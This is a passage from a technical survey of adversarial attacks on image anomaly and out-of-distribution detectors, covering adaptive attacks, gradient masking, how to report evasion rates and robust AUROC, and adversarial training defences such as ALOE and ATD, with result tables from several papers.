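Leaving part of the detector out of the attack can change the result completely. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, attacked detectors that compare the features of a batch of images with those of normal images. They altered normal CIFAR-10 images so that a network mislabelled them but their features stayed statistically close to normal. When the attack matched features only in the layer just before the output, SAMMD, a detector that uses that layer, recognised about 1% of batches of 100 altered images. Detectors using earlier layers, up to the 14th, still recognised between 80% and 100%. When the attack matched all the layers at once, the detection rate was between 0% and 3% at every layer, and the classifier still mislabelled 97% of the images.

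In this check, masking shows up as a large drop in the detector's performance once the attack passes through a part that it previously skipped, because the earlier robustness came from that omission. If the full attack does worse than a simpler one, its gradients are unreliable and the tester should repair it before publishing. Until then, the fair figure is the one based on the most successful attack on each image.

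### TriScore and the weight on the detector

*TriScore* combines the energy score, after subtracting average logits, with two other signals. One estimates the smallest change in the network's features that would erase the top class's lead. The other measures how much the output changes when the detector flips or crops the image. The final score gives more weight to whichever signal is most unusual for the image. Across ten attacks aimed only at the classifier, its mean AUROC was 0.62 to 0.72 on the four networks tested, higher than that of 15 other post-hoc detectors on every network.

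The paper then reports an attack on the detector as well. It starts from normal images and has to make the classifier wrong while keeping the anomaly score low. With $L$ for the classifier's loss and $\lambda$ for the weight on the detector, each step follows the sign of

$$\frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|} - \lambda\, \frac{\nabla_x s}{\|\nabla_x s\|}$$

Scaling both gradients to length 1 makes $\lambda$ comparable between networks. One of the three signals divides by the length of another gradient, so its exact derivative would need second derivatives. The attack recomputes that length at every step but treats it as a constant when differentiating, which is a form of BPDA. Before the attack, the researchers confirmed that their differentiable version of the detector gave the same scores as the real one on unaltered images. This check catches many coding errors.

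The attack used 40 steps at 4/255, without restarts, on 2,000 images per network. The table gives the percentage of images that the classifier mislabelled and the detector accepted, with the detector's threshold set to flag 5% of normal images. Each middle column is for one value of $\lambda$, and the last column gives the classifier's error rate before the attack, calculated from the number of images it labelled correctly.

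| Network | Weight 0 | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 4 | Errors without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 70.7 | 26.2 | 24.2 | 24.4 |
| RegNet | 44.7 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 87.4 | 17.6 | 14.8 | 14.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2 | 82.4 | 86.5 | 80.6 | 24.7 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| Swin-T | 16.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 31.0 | 21.6 | 19.0 |

On Swin-T, the attack on the classifier alone succeeded for 16.3% of images, so the detector seemed to catch most attacks. Giving the detector a small weight in the attack raised the success rate to 99.3%. But a tester who chose a weight of 4 would have reported success rates close to the classifiers' ordinary error rates, apparently because the attack kept images below the detector's threshold but changed hardly any labels. On ResNet-50, the attack with that weight did much worse than the one that ignored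 the detector.

So the weight has to be tuned separately for each network. The grid in the table is coarse, and on ResNet-50 the best value was the smallest one above zero, so the true optimum could lie on either side of it. A stronger test would try several weights on every image and count a success if any of them worked. Kaya and colleagues found the same trade-off between fooling the classifier and evading the detector. At a weight of 1, all of their altered images fooled the classifier, but SAMMD detected 20% of batches of 300. At 32, the figures were 97% and 6%, and at 128 they were 58% and 0.3%.

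An attacker who wants to hide an anomalous image needs only a low anomaly score, so the attack has no weight to balance competing aims. It needs one when there is a second aim, such as hiding a crate without raising the scores of the road beside it.

The perturbed images also evaded five simpler detectors, including MSP and energy, at least 99% of the time, although nobody had optimised them against those detectors. *TriScore* states that its detector is not robust to an attacker who takes it into account, and limits its claim to attacks on the classifier.

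### A few-shot detector with a substitute gradient

The detector in Khan and Krawczyk (2025), *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, needs only a few normal images of a product. DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, divides each image into 1,024 patches and computes features for each. The detector stores the features from the normal images and scores each patch of a new image by the distance from its features to the nearest stored features. The image's score is the mean of the highest 1% of its patch scores, or about ten patches.

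Small changes to an image can switch which stored patch is nearest, and Khan and Krawczyk found the resulting gradient too noisy for PGD. They trained a small network, DistanceProbe, to take a patch's features and predict its distance to the nearest stored patch, then used the network's gradient for the attack. Its predictions ranked held-out patches much as the true distances did, with a rank correlation above 0.85 in every category. However, they trained it only on normal images, and an evasion attack starts from images with defects.

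The defence has two parts. PatchShift scores eight slightly shifted versions of the image and takes the median at each position. FeaturePurifier is a small network trained to undo the effect of perturbations on the features. The plain attack ignores both parts. The adaptive attack averages the gradient over ten random shifts at each step (EOT), uses BPDA for the shift and differentiates through FeaturePurifier directly. The table gives image-level AUROC with four stored images and a budget of 8/255. All the attacks raise the scores of normal images and lower those of anomalous ones.

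| Dataset | Defended, no attack | Undefended, PGD | Defended, one step | Defended, PGD | Defended, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 0.977 | 0.258 | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.671 |
| VisA | 0.895 | 0.249 | 0.733 | 0.618 | 0.625 |
| MPDD | 0.763 | 0.321 | 0.616 | 0.594 | 0.554 |

Khan and Krawczyk write that the detector scored 5 to 10 points lower under the adaptive attack than under plain PGD in most cases. In their figures, it scored 9.1 points lower on MVTec AD and 4.0 lower on MPDD, but 0.7 points higher on VisA, where the adaptive attack was weaker. When they measured how well the detector located defects, the adaptive attack was weaker on two of the three datasets, by 7 points on VisA. An attacker who knows about the defence can still run plain PGD, so these weaker results mean the adaptive attack was not finding the worst perturbations.

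They conclude that their tests rule out gradient masking. One argument is that a one-step attack did less damage than PGD on all three datasets in the table. (For locating defects on MPDD, the one-step attack did slightly more damage, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.) Another is that performance fell smoothly as the budget grew. That sweep used plain PGD and stopped at 16/255, where the AUROC was still 0.67 on MVTec AD and 0.54 on VisA. The adaptive attack lowered the AUROC on MVTec AD to 0.67 at half that budget. Because plain PGD ignores the defence, its smooth curve is weak evidence about attacks that take the defence into account.

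The undefended column gives another reason to doubt that the attack is strong enough. Khan and Krawczyk's 20-step attack left the undefended detector with an AUROC of 0.258. Nafez and colleagues used 1,000 steps at the same budget against PatchCore, which also compares patches with a stored bank, and its AUROC on MVTec AD fell to 0.039. The two detectors use different features, so the comparison isn't exact, but Khan and Krawczyk's attack could probably be made stronger.

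The attack's objective may explain part of this. As in the main attack in *PatchGuard*, it inverts the anomaly map, which can leave an anomalous image with a high overall score. A stronger attack could also do without DistanceProbe by replacing the smallest distance with a smooth minimum over all stored patches, $-T\log\sum_i e^{-d_i/T}$. The gradient of this smooth minimum doesn't jump when the nearest patch changes.

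The adaptive figures of 0.671, 0.625 and 0.554 therefore look like upper estimates. Still, the defence does make attacks harder, since the figures at the same budget were only 0.249 to 0.321 without it.

### ROSS and a median over noisy copies

ROSS, the detector that Stoica and colleagues propose, also relies on randomness. It makes 25 copies of the image, adds independent Gaussian noise to each and computes an existing anomaly score for every copy. Let $m$ be the median of these scores and $D$ their median absolute deviation, which measures how much they vary. ROSS rewards stable scores, but only if the image already looks normal. With higher scores meaning more anomalous, its formula simplifies to

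$$s_{\text{ROSS}}(x) = m - \frac{\lambda}{D}\,\max(0,\; \tau - m)$$

where $\tau$ is the 95th percentile of $m$ on held-out normal images and $\lambda$ is 0.05. Suppose $\tau$ is 1 and an image has a median of 0.6. If its scores vary by 0.02, ROSS gives it −0.4. If they vary by 0.1, it gets 0.4. An image with a median above 1 keeps its median, however stable it is.

Under this formula, the reward can't move a score across $\tau$, so a detector with its threshold at $\tau$ flags exactly the images that the median alone would flag. An attacker who wants to evade that detector can therefore ignore the reward and only needs to bring the scores of 13 of the 25 noisy copies below $\tau$. The reward still changes the AUROC, because it reorders the images below $\tau$.

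For the main tables, Stoica and colleagues ran 40 steps of PGD on the existing score, without the noise or median that ROSS adds, and then gave the perturbed images to ROSS. This attacks an undefended score such as GEN, which measures the entropy of the softmax output, directly, but it is only a transferred attack on ROSS. At 4/255 on CIFAR-10, evasion left an AUROC of 0.24 for GEN and 0.72 for ROSS built on GEN, but the two figures come from different kinds of attack.

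The mismatch is large. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of about 5.5, while a perturbation of 4/255 moves it by at most 0.87. The attack takes its gradients at the image itself, and ROSS scores only copies that lie more than six times as far away as the attack can reach. Stoica and colleagues varied the noise, with these results for AUROC on CIFAR-10:

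| Standard deviation of the noise | No attack | Evasion at 4/255 | Evasion at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.557 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.667 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.716 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.572 | 0.505 |

AUROC under attack rose with the noise level, up to 0.1. Averaging over noise can smooth a score and make it harder to move. But more noise also takes the noisy copies further from the point where the attack computed its gradients, which weakens the attack without making the detector robust. With a transferred attack, we can't tell these two effects apart. The attack was still strong enough on CIFAR-100, where evasion at 8/255 left all four versions of ROSS with an AUROC between 0.38 and 0.45.

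Appendix D of the paper reports an EOT attack aimed at ROSS itself, on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 with five noisy samples. It was weaker than plain PGD, leaving the detector's AUROC about 3 points higher and its FPR95 about 7 points lower. Stoica and colleagues take this as support for their main tables. They argue that the existing score gives precise gradients while EOT gives noisy ones, and they cite earlier work that found EOT gains nothing over PGD until the noise reaches a standard deviation of about 0.5. They also say that gradient-free attacks could not reliably degrade ROSS at budgets up to 8/255, but they give no figures.

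The existing score's gradient is precise, but ROSS computes a different function. When an attack with full knowledge of a defence does worse than one that ignores it, the most likely explanation is that the informed attack needs improving. Five samples may be too few. An exact median also passes back a gradient only from the middle copy, so the attack learns nothing from the others. A better attack would start from the image that plain PGD found, average the existing score's gradient over perhaps 100 fresh noisy copies at each step, leave out the reward for stability and run until the median stops falling. Until someone tries this, 0.72 is best read as an upper limit on ROSS's AUROC at 4/255. The published tests don't establish whether its gradients are masked.

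### Whether to require adaptive tests

Researchers disagree about whether every new OOD detector should face adaptive attacks. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 post-hoc detectors on images altered to fool the classifier, and judged all 16 inadequate. They propose four levels of testing. The first uses strong standard attacks with sensible settings, and the second adds larger datasets and other networks. At the third, the detector's designers develop a countermeasure to attacks, and at the fourth they contend with adaptive attacks. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues want every new detector to reach at least the first level, but do not regard defence against adaptive attacks as the ultimate goal of OOD detection.

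They argue that even the first level would expose limits that researchers now overlook, because the usual benchmarks contain no attacks. They observe that detectors tend to do well on natural anomalies or on adversarial images, but rarely on both. They also think a detector doesn't have to be a complete defence, and they expect attackers to find a way around any defence eventually.

Their own results show how misleading the first level can be. With ImageNet-1K and a ResNet-50 classifier, the Mahalanobis detector separated PGD-altered images from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9995, while most of the other detectors scored below 0.1. But the PGD attack targeted only the classifier and was not designed to keep the Mahalanobis distance small. When the attack described earlier directly targeted a Mahalanobis score on a different network, a change of only 1/255 was enough to push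 the AUROC below chance. Even non-adaptive attacks on the same ResNet-50 gave much lower AUROCs than PGD did, with 0.53 for a one-step attack and 0.49 for DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label.

Kaya and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for the other side. Their attack defeated five published detectors of adversarial images. The designers of three of these had already run adaptive attacks and called their detectors secure, but the new attack brought them close to chance without being tailored to each detector. It also stopped a then state-of-the-art OOD detector from telling OOD images from normal ones. This partly supports Lorenz and colleagues, since passing one adaptive test is evidently weak evidence that a detector is secure. But it is a poor reason to omit the test, because without it those detectors would have looked at least as secure.

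It seems most reasonable to base the testing requirement on what a detector's designers claim. A detector meant only for natural anomalies can do without an adaptive test if its designers state that limit. If they describe it as robust to attack, it needs a test that attacks the whole detector, with code that lets others try stronger attacks. The compute required is a weak objection for post-hoc detectors. The sweep over six weights in *TriScore* took 480,000 attack steps per network, and it overturned the impression that the attacks on the classifier had given.

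## Measuring and reporting performance across budgets

To make attack results comparable, researchers report the evasion rate at a fixed threshold, the robust AUROC (the AUROC computed on attacked images) and, less often, the smallest budget that lets each anomaly pass. These measures can give very different impressions of the same detector.

### How the measures relate

The evasion rate needs a threshold $\tau$, which the tester chooses beforehand on unaltered normal images. If $x'$ is the image that an attack with budget ε makes from the anomaly $x$, then

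$$E(\varepsilon) = \Pr\big(s(x') \le \tau\big)$$

$E(0)$ is the detector's miss rate with no attack. Some testers count only the anomalies that the detector caught before the attack, which gives $(E(\varepsilon)-E(0))/(1-E(0))$. Anyone who knows $E(0)$ can convert one version into the other.

The smallest budget belongs to a single anomaly:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\big\{\, \|\delta\| \;:\; s(x+\delta) \le \tau \,\big\}$$

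A tester can find the smallest budget that evades the detector by bisection. To search a range of 16 brightness levels, the tester attacks with a budget of 8 levels, then with 4 if that worked or 12 if it failed, and so on. Six runs narrow the answer to a quarter of a level. The result is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed with a smaller budget.

An anomaly evades at budget ε exactly when the smallest budget that lets it evade is at most ε. The curve of evasion rates is therefore the cumulative distribution of these smallest budgets, and their median is the budget at which the curve reaches 50%. An anomaly's clean score doesn't determine its smallest budget. With a threshold of 1.6, an anomaly that scores 5 and whose score falls by 4 per brightness level needs a budget of 0.85 levels, while one that scores 3 and whose score falls by 1 per level needs 1.4.

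Robust AUROC uses no threshold. It compares attacked anomalies with normal images, which the tester may have attacked too.

### A worked example

Suppose the scores of normal images follow a normal distribution with mean 0, those of anomalies follow one with mean 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.645 then flags 5% of normal images. Suppose also that each 1/255 of budget lets the attacker move any score by 1. If the attacker lowers the anomalies' scores with a budget of $b$ levels,

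$$E = \Phi(1.645 - 3 + b) \qquad\qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{3-b}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The $\sqrt{2}$ is the standard deviation of the difference between two scores.

| Attack | AUROC | Anomalies missed | Normal images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 9% | 5% |
| Anomalies, 1/255 | 0.92 | 36% | 5% |
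| Anomalies, 2/255 | 0.76 | 74% | 5% |
| Anomalies, 3/255 | 0.50 | 95% | 5% |
| Anomalies, 4/255 | 0.24 | 99.6% | 5% |
| Both sets, 2/255 | 0.24 | 74% | 64% |
| Normal images, 4/255 | 0.24 | 9% | 99% |

At 2/255, the detector misses 74% of anomalies, even though its AUROC is 0.76. The median smallest budget that evades detection is 1.36 levels. The AUROC is high because it also counts how often anomalies rank above normal images with low scores. A threshold of 0 would catch 84% of the attacked anomalies, but it would flag half of all normal images.

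The last three rows show three different failures with the same AUROC, so someone who reads "robust AUROC 0.24" without being told which set was attacked can't tell whether the attack hid anomalies, caused false alarms or did both.

A weakness of the evasion rate is that it depends on the threshold. At a budget of 2/255, a threshold that flags 10% of normal images lets 61% of anomalies pass, and one that flags 1% lets 91% pass. The AUROC is 0.76 at both thresholds. Two evasion rates are comparable only if their thresholds flag the same share of normal images.

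### What an AUROC below 0.5 means

In the example, the AUROC falls to 0.5, or chance level, at a budget of 3/255. There, the attacked anomalies have the same distribution of scores as the normal images, and the detector flags 5% of each. When the AUROC is below 0.5, the attacked anomalies usually score as more normal than real normal images.

At 8/255, the attacked anomalies in the example have a mean score of −5, so a second alarm for scores below −1.645 would catch almost all of them but add another 5% of false alarms. An attacker who knew about this alarm would stop near 0, where neither alarm would go off. An AUROC close to 0 shows how far the attack can push the scores, which is usually further than it needs to evade detection.

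An attack that stops as soon as each anomaly passes has the opposite effect on AUROC. In the example, at a budget of 4/255, its evasion rate is still 99.6%, but AUROC is about 0.94 because most normal images score well below the attacked anomalies.

### What an AUROC reveals about evasion

Many papers report AUROC under attack and no evasion rate. If the tester left the normal images unaltered, the AUROC still limits what the evasion rate can be. AUROC equals the average detection rate over thresholds drawn at random from the scores of normal images. When $\tau$ flags 5% of normal images, 95% of those thresholds lie at or below $\tau$, and at each of them the detector catches at least as many anomalies as it does at $\tau$. So the AUROC is at least $0.95\,(1-E)$, which gives

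$$E \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\text{AUROC}}{0.95}$$

An AUROC of 0.24 implies that at least 75% of anomalies evade. The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the evasion rate, $E \le (1-\text{AUROC})/0.05$, which is informative only for an AUROC above 0.95. At an AUROC of 0.76, the evasion rate could be anything from 20% to 100%, and even at 0.94 every anomaly could evade.

Inkawhich and colleagues report both measures, which is rare. Their detector uses CLIP to compare an image with the names of the normal classes, and they count the attacked images that pass a threshold accepting 95% of clean normal images. When they computed the attack on the detector's own model, starting from random noise, the AUROC was at most 0.002 and every image passed. When they computed it on two other CLIP models and transferred it, the AUROC was much higher, but most images still passed. With photographs of pets as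 normal data, the AUROC was 0.80 and 69% of the attacked images passed. With 20 ImageNet classes, the AUROC was 0.72 and 83% passed. If the gap between the means in the Gaussian example were set to match these AUROCs, the evasion rates would be similar, at 68% and 80%, so the example is not an unusually bad case.

For false alarms, the same researchers compute the AUROC between clean normal images and attacked ones. A high value therefore means that the attack worked, though a reader used to the ordinary convention might take it for a sign of robustness. With 100 ImageNet classes as normal data, one CLIP model had an AUROC of 0.92 by this measure at 16/255, and the detector flagged 50% of the attacked images.

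### Curves for undefended scores

Stoica and colleagues attacked five undefended scores at three ℓ∞ budgets, using PGD with 40 steps. The scores were MSP, energy, GEN, ODIN and fDBD, which estimates how far an image's features lie from the boundaries between classes. The networks were ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROC averaged over six sets of anomalies.

| Score | Evasion, 2/255 | Evasion, 4/255 | Evasion, 8/255 | False alarms, 2/255 | False alarms, 4/255 | False alarms, 8/255 |
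|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.038 | 0.684 | 0.487 | 0.279 |
| Energy | 0.552 | 0.229 | 0.032 | 0.723 | 0.512 | 0.208 |
| GEN | 0.569 | 0.241 | 0.035 | 0.720 | 0.524 | 0.260 |
| ODIN | 0.526 | 0.259 | 0.056 | 0.691 | 0.504 | 0.248 |
| fDBD | 0.695 | 0.435 | 0.179 | 0.762 | 0.589 | 0.355 |

For MSP, the AUROCs under evasion imply that at least 39% of anomalies pass at 2/255, 74% at 4/255 and 96% at 8/255. The true rates are probably higher, since these bounds assume the most favourable shape of the score distributions. By linear interpolation, evasion lowers the AUROC to 0.5 at a budget between 2.2/255 and 2.5/255 for four of the scores, and at 3.5/255 for fDBD. fDBD is therefore the hardest of the five to attack here, but it is not robust, because without a defence it ranks anomalies worse than chance at 4/255.

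The curves cross, so a test at one budget can give a ranking that doesn't hold at another. Under the false-alarm attack, energy did better than MSP at 2/255 and worse at 8/255. The direction of attack also matters. On CIFAR-10, evasion damaged every score more than false alarms did at every budget. On CIFAR-100, energy was slightly more vulnerable to false alarms, with an AUROC of 0.021 at 8/255, compared with 0.052 under evasion. The paper's table gives ODIN's AUROC on CIFAR-100 at 4/255 as 0.314 under evasion and 0.278 under false alarms, but its text swaps the two values and so concludes that evasion hurts ODIN more.

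Stoica and colleagues give no clean AUROC for the five undefended scores, so the curves have no starting point. The nearest figure is 0.912, the clean AUROC of ROSS built on GEN with the least noise. Performance on clean images fell as they added noise, so GEN alone probably started at about 0.912 or higher. If so, the attack at 2/255 lowered GEN's AUROC by roughly 0.34, and raising the budget to 4/255 lowered it by about the same amount again.

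They do give an FPR95 for each cell, such as 92.6% for MSP under evasion at 2/255, but this probably isn't an evasion rate. An appendix links the figure to the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images. At that threshold, ROSS and its plain median should accept almost the same anomalies, because the reward for stability in ROSS can't move an image across it. But on clean CIFAR-10 images, with GEN as the existing score, their FPR95 values are 45.8% and 53.8%. The figure therefore seems to be the share of normal images flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalies. For an evasion attack, that means resetting the threshold after seeing the attacked anomalies, which a deployed detector can't do. The two versions of FPR95 agree in the Gaussian example because both sets of scores have the same spread, but they can differ on real scores.

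### Large pretrained models

By 2022, detectors built on large pretrained vision transformers could separate CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of about 0.98, slightly above a human benchmark of 0.96. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* showed that perturbing the anomalies by 1/255 pushed MSP, the Mahalanobis score and the CLIP detector below chance. The next table shows how much the result for distance scores depends on the size of the image the attacker may change, and how much averaging two detectors helps. Each cell gives the AUROC before and after an evasion attack at 1/255.

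| Model | Size of attacked image | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vision transformer | 32 × 32 | 0.98 → 0.93 | 0.97 → 0.90 |
| Large vision transformer | 384 × 384 | 0.98 → 0.41 | 0.97 → 0.72 |
| Large vision transformer | 224 × 224 | 0.98 → 0.56 | 0.97 → 0.70 |
| Transformer combined with a ResNet | 224 × 224 | 0.97 → 0.55 | 0.97 → 0.69 |
| Average of the two models above | 224 × 224 | 0.98 → 0.69 | 0.98 → 0.79 |

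The first two rows use the same photographs and the same network. They differ only in whether the attacker alters the small CIFAR image or the enlarged version that the network receives. A curve for "1/255 on CIFAR-10" is therefore ambiguous unless the tester states whether the budget applies before or after the image is enlarged.

Averaging two models raised the AUROC under attack by about 0.1. The paper lists a loss of 9.05 points for the last cell, but its figures, 97.69% and 78.64%, give 19.05. The attack covered 128 anomalies, so an AUROC near 0.4 has a sampling error of about ±0.05, and the test at 32 × 32 used only 32 anomalies. Sampling error could explain the small differences between models, but the large differences are too big for that.

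The Mahalanobis score was no more robust on an easier task. It separated SVHN house numbers from CIFAR-100 images, which look very different, with an AUROC of 0.99. At a budget of 1/255, the AUROC fell to 0.34, lower than the 0.41 for CIFAR-10 anomalies.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked a vision transformer at larger budgets, with CIFAR-10 as normal data and eight sets of anomalies. They included OpenMax, which recalibrates the classifier's outputs with a statistical model of each class. The table gives the AUROC without an attack and at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255.

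| Score | No attack | Normal images attacked | Anomalies attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.975 | 0.578, 0.448 | 0.280, 0.172 | 0.013, 0.002 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.260, 0.136 | 0.571, 0.495 | 0.004, 0.000 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.951 | 0.526, 0.427 | 0.493, 0.446 | 0.043, 0.025 |
| OpenMax | 0.984 | 0.339, 0.346 | 0.355, 0.291 | 0.007, 0.004 |

The Mahalanobis score has the best clean result and, against evasion alone, the best result under attack. But its curve barely falls between 4/255 and 8/255, and the attack may have been too weak, since it used 10 steps from one random start. OpenMax also does slightly better at 8/255 than at 4/255 when the normal images are attacked, which would not happen if the attack were fully effective. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the same type of model on TinyImageNet with 100 steps, and evasion at 4/255 reduced the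 AUROC to 0.208 for Mahalanobis and 0.040 for MSP. The harder dataset may explain part of the difference, but the CIFAR-10 figures for evasion are best read as upper estimates of performance under attack.

Averages over several anomaly sets also hide a wide spread. The relative Mahalanobis score's AUROC of 0.446 under evasion at 8/255 is an average that includes 0.235 for photographs of birds and 0.621 for COIL-100, a collection of household objects on a plain background. Birds are one of the ten normal classes in CIFAR-10, so the bird photographs were already hard to detect as anomalies, with a clean AUROC of 0.760.

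More recent models are still vulnerable. Khan and Krawczyk tested their DINOv2 detector without its defences at a budget of 8/255, attacking both normal and defective products. Its AUROC on MVTec AD fell from 0.965 to 0.208 with one stored normal image per product, and from 0.980 to 0.235 with eight. Storing more normal images improved detection on clean images but made little difference under attack, where the AUROC stayed between 0.208 and 0.258 for every number of images they tried. These results cover only one budget, and because both sets were attacked, they don't give a lower bound on the evasion rate.

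### A reporting list

Khan and Krawczyk also repeated each test with three random seeds. With four stored images on MVTec AD, the standard deviation of the AUROC was 0.001 without an attack and 0.031 with one. On MPDD, a set of metal parts, it reached 0.058 under attack with two stored images. A single run is therefore not enough to measure performance under attack, even when results on clean data vary little between seeds.

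The evasion rate has sampling error too. If 74% of 200 anomalies evade the detector, the 95% interval is about 68% to 80%. Estimating the threshold adds some uncertainty. In the worked example, estimating it from 1,000 normal images should by itself shift the evasion rate at 2/255 by about 2 percentage points from one sample of normal images to another.

The following table lists what a reader needs to interpret or repeat a test. The last column applies the list to the undefended scores in Stoica and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results.

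| Item | What to state | CIFAR-10 results |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | The norm, and the image size at which it applies | ℓ∞ |
| Budgets | Enough values to show where detection collapses | 2, 4 and 8/255 |
| Attacked set | Anomalies, normal images or both | One set at a time, with the direction explained in an appendix |
| Threshold rule | The false-alarm rate, and the images used to set it | Probably reset for each attack, so no evasion rate at a fixed threshold |
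| Steps | Their number and size | 40 steps, size not given |
| Restarts | Their number, and where each run starts | Not given |
| Attack objective | The function whose gradient the attack follows | The score under test, though it is unclear whether the attack on ODIN includes ODIN's own change to the input |
| Clean result | Every measure at a budget of zero | Missing |
| Variation between runs | The spread over seeds or trained networks | Mean of three networks, no spread |

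The missing clean results and the moving threshold are the more serious gaps, because they prevent readers from working out how many of the missed anomalies the detector would have caught without the attack. The missing details about steps and restarts matter less, since a stronger attack could only lower the AUROCs, and the conclusion that these five scores fail would still hold.

A tester who tried only 4/255 and 8/255 on the detector in the worked example would find evasion rates of 99.6% and 100%, but would not learn that detection collapses between 1/255 and 3/255. Because this detector fails at such small perturbations, an extra run would be most informative at a smaller budget.

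A full report on that detector would fit in a few lines: "We perturbed only the anomalies, using an ℓ∞ attack at the network's input size. We set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores for 1,000 unaltered normal images. We ran PGD on the detector's own score with 1,000 steps and ten random starts. The evasion rate was 9% without an attack, 36% at 1/255, 74% at 2/255 and 99.6% at 4/255. The corresponding AUROC values were 0.98, 0.92, 0.76 and 0.24." The report would also give the standard deviation of each result over several trained networks.

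## What defences preserve, and at what budget

Undefended detectors lose most of their ability to rank anomalies when the perturbation budget is a few brightness levels. Training defences are designed to keep the anomaly score steady under larger perturbations, and they differ mainly in which images they attack during training.

### Training on attacked outliers

The simplest defence is ordinary adversarial training of the classifier on normal images. This keeps the classifier's output steady near those images, but the training loss doesn't measure how the network behaves elsewhere. Suppose a feature is close to 0 for every normal image and equals 5 for an anomaly. Training penalises steep changes in the output when the feature is near 0, but the output can still change steeply near 5, where an evasion attack starts.

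Chen and colleagues designed ALOE to cover both regions. At each training step, PGD alters normal images so that the classifier becomes less sure of the correct class $y$. It also alters outliers, the examples of anomalies used in training, to push the output away from equal probabilities for all $K$ classes. The classifier then learns from both altered sets:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big[-\log p_y(x+\delta)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x+\delta)\Big]$$

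The ALOE experiments set $\lambda$ to 0.5 and took the outliers from a large collection of small web images. The table compares ALOE with three simpler training methods on CIFAR-10, before and after an attack with a budget of 1/255 on both normal images and anomalies. The last column gives the share of anomalies missed when the threshold accepts 95% of normal images.

| Training data | AUROC | Anomalies missed |
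|---|---|---|
| Unaltered normal images and outliers | 0.985 → 0.251 | 4% → 100% |
| Attacked normal images only | 0.872 → 0.667 | 67% → 98% |
| Attacked normal images, unaltered outliers | 0.978 → 0.784 | 10% → 89% |
| Attacked normal images and outliers (ALOE) | 0.983 → 0.913 | 5% → 54% |

Attacking the outliers during training clearly helped. But even with an AUROC of 0.913, ALOE let more than half of the anomalies pass at the smallest budget in common use. Ordinary classification accuracy fell slightly on CIFAR-10, from 94.1% to 93.9%, and more on CIFAR-100, from 75.3% to 71.6%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

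Protecting anomalies can make normal images easier to attack. Azizmalayeri and colleagues show this with points on a plane. When they attacked only the normal points in training, the network left a wide margin around those points. When they attacked only the outliers, the boundary moved closer to the normal points, which helped against evasion but made false alarms easier to cause. When they attacked both, the margin grew only in directions without outliers.

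The ATOM defence concentrates on evasion and isn't designed to protect normal images from false-alarm attacks. During training, it searches a large pool for outliers that the current model gives low anomaly scores, and attacks those, because outliers that already score far above the threshold would improve the model little.

### ATD and the 2022 re-evaluation

ATD, the defence by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, replaces the classifier's confidence with a separate network trained to tell normal from anomalous. It has three parts:

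- A feature extractor $f$, taken from a classifier that was adversarially trained on normal images with a method called HAT, which gives up less clean accuracy than the standard one.
- A generator $G$, which turns random numbers $u$ into made-up features.
- A discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that a set of features comes from a normal image. The anomaly score is $1 - D$.

PGD alters normal images to lower $D$ and real outliers to raise it. The discriminator learns to resist both changes and to reject the generated features, while the generator learns to produce features that the discriminator accepts:

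$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}} \log \min_{\delta} D(f(x+\delta)) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}} \log\Big(1-\max_{\delta} D(f(x+\delta))\Big) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{u} \log\big(1-D(G(u))\big)$$

The weight $\alpha$ is 0.5. The generator is meant to supply a wider range of anomalies than any fixed set of outliers. It generates features instead of images because features have fewer dimensions and are easier to imitate. Azizmalayeri and colleagues do not attack the generated features, both because the generator is already trained to make the discriminator misclassify them and because attacking them made training less effective.

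They then compared ATD with earlier defences on CIFAR-10, averaging over eight sets of anomalies. The table gives AUROC.

| Defence | No attack | Anomalies attacked, 4/255 | Anomalies attacked, 8/255 | Normal images attacked, 8/255 | Both attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, MSP score | 0.735 | 0.564 | 0.442 | 0.462 | 0.174 |
| HAT, OpenMax score | 0.821 | 0.741 | 0.648 | 0.613 | 0.415 |
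| ATOM | 0.983 | not given | 0.447 | 0.156 | 0.067 |
| ALOE, MSP score | 0.843 | 0.612 | 0.538 | 0.664 | 0.287 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.919 | 0.862 | 0.837 | 0.693 |

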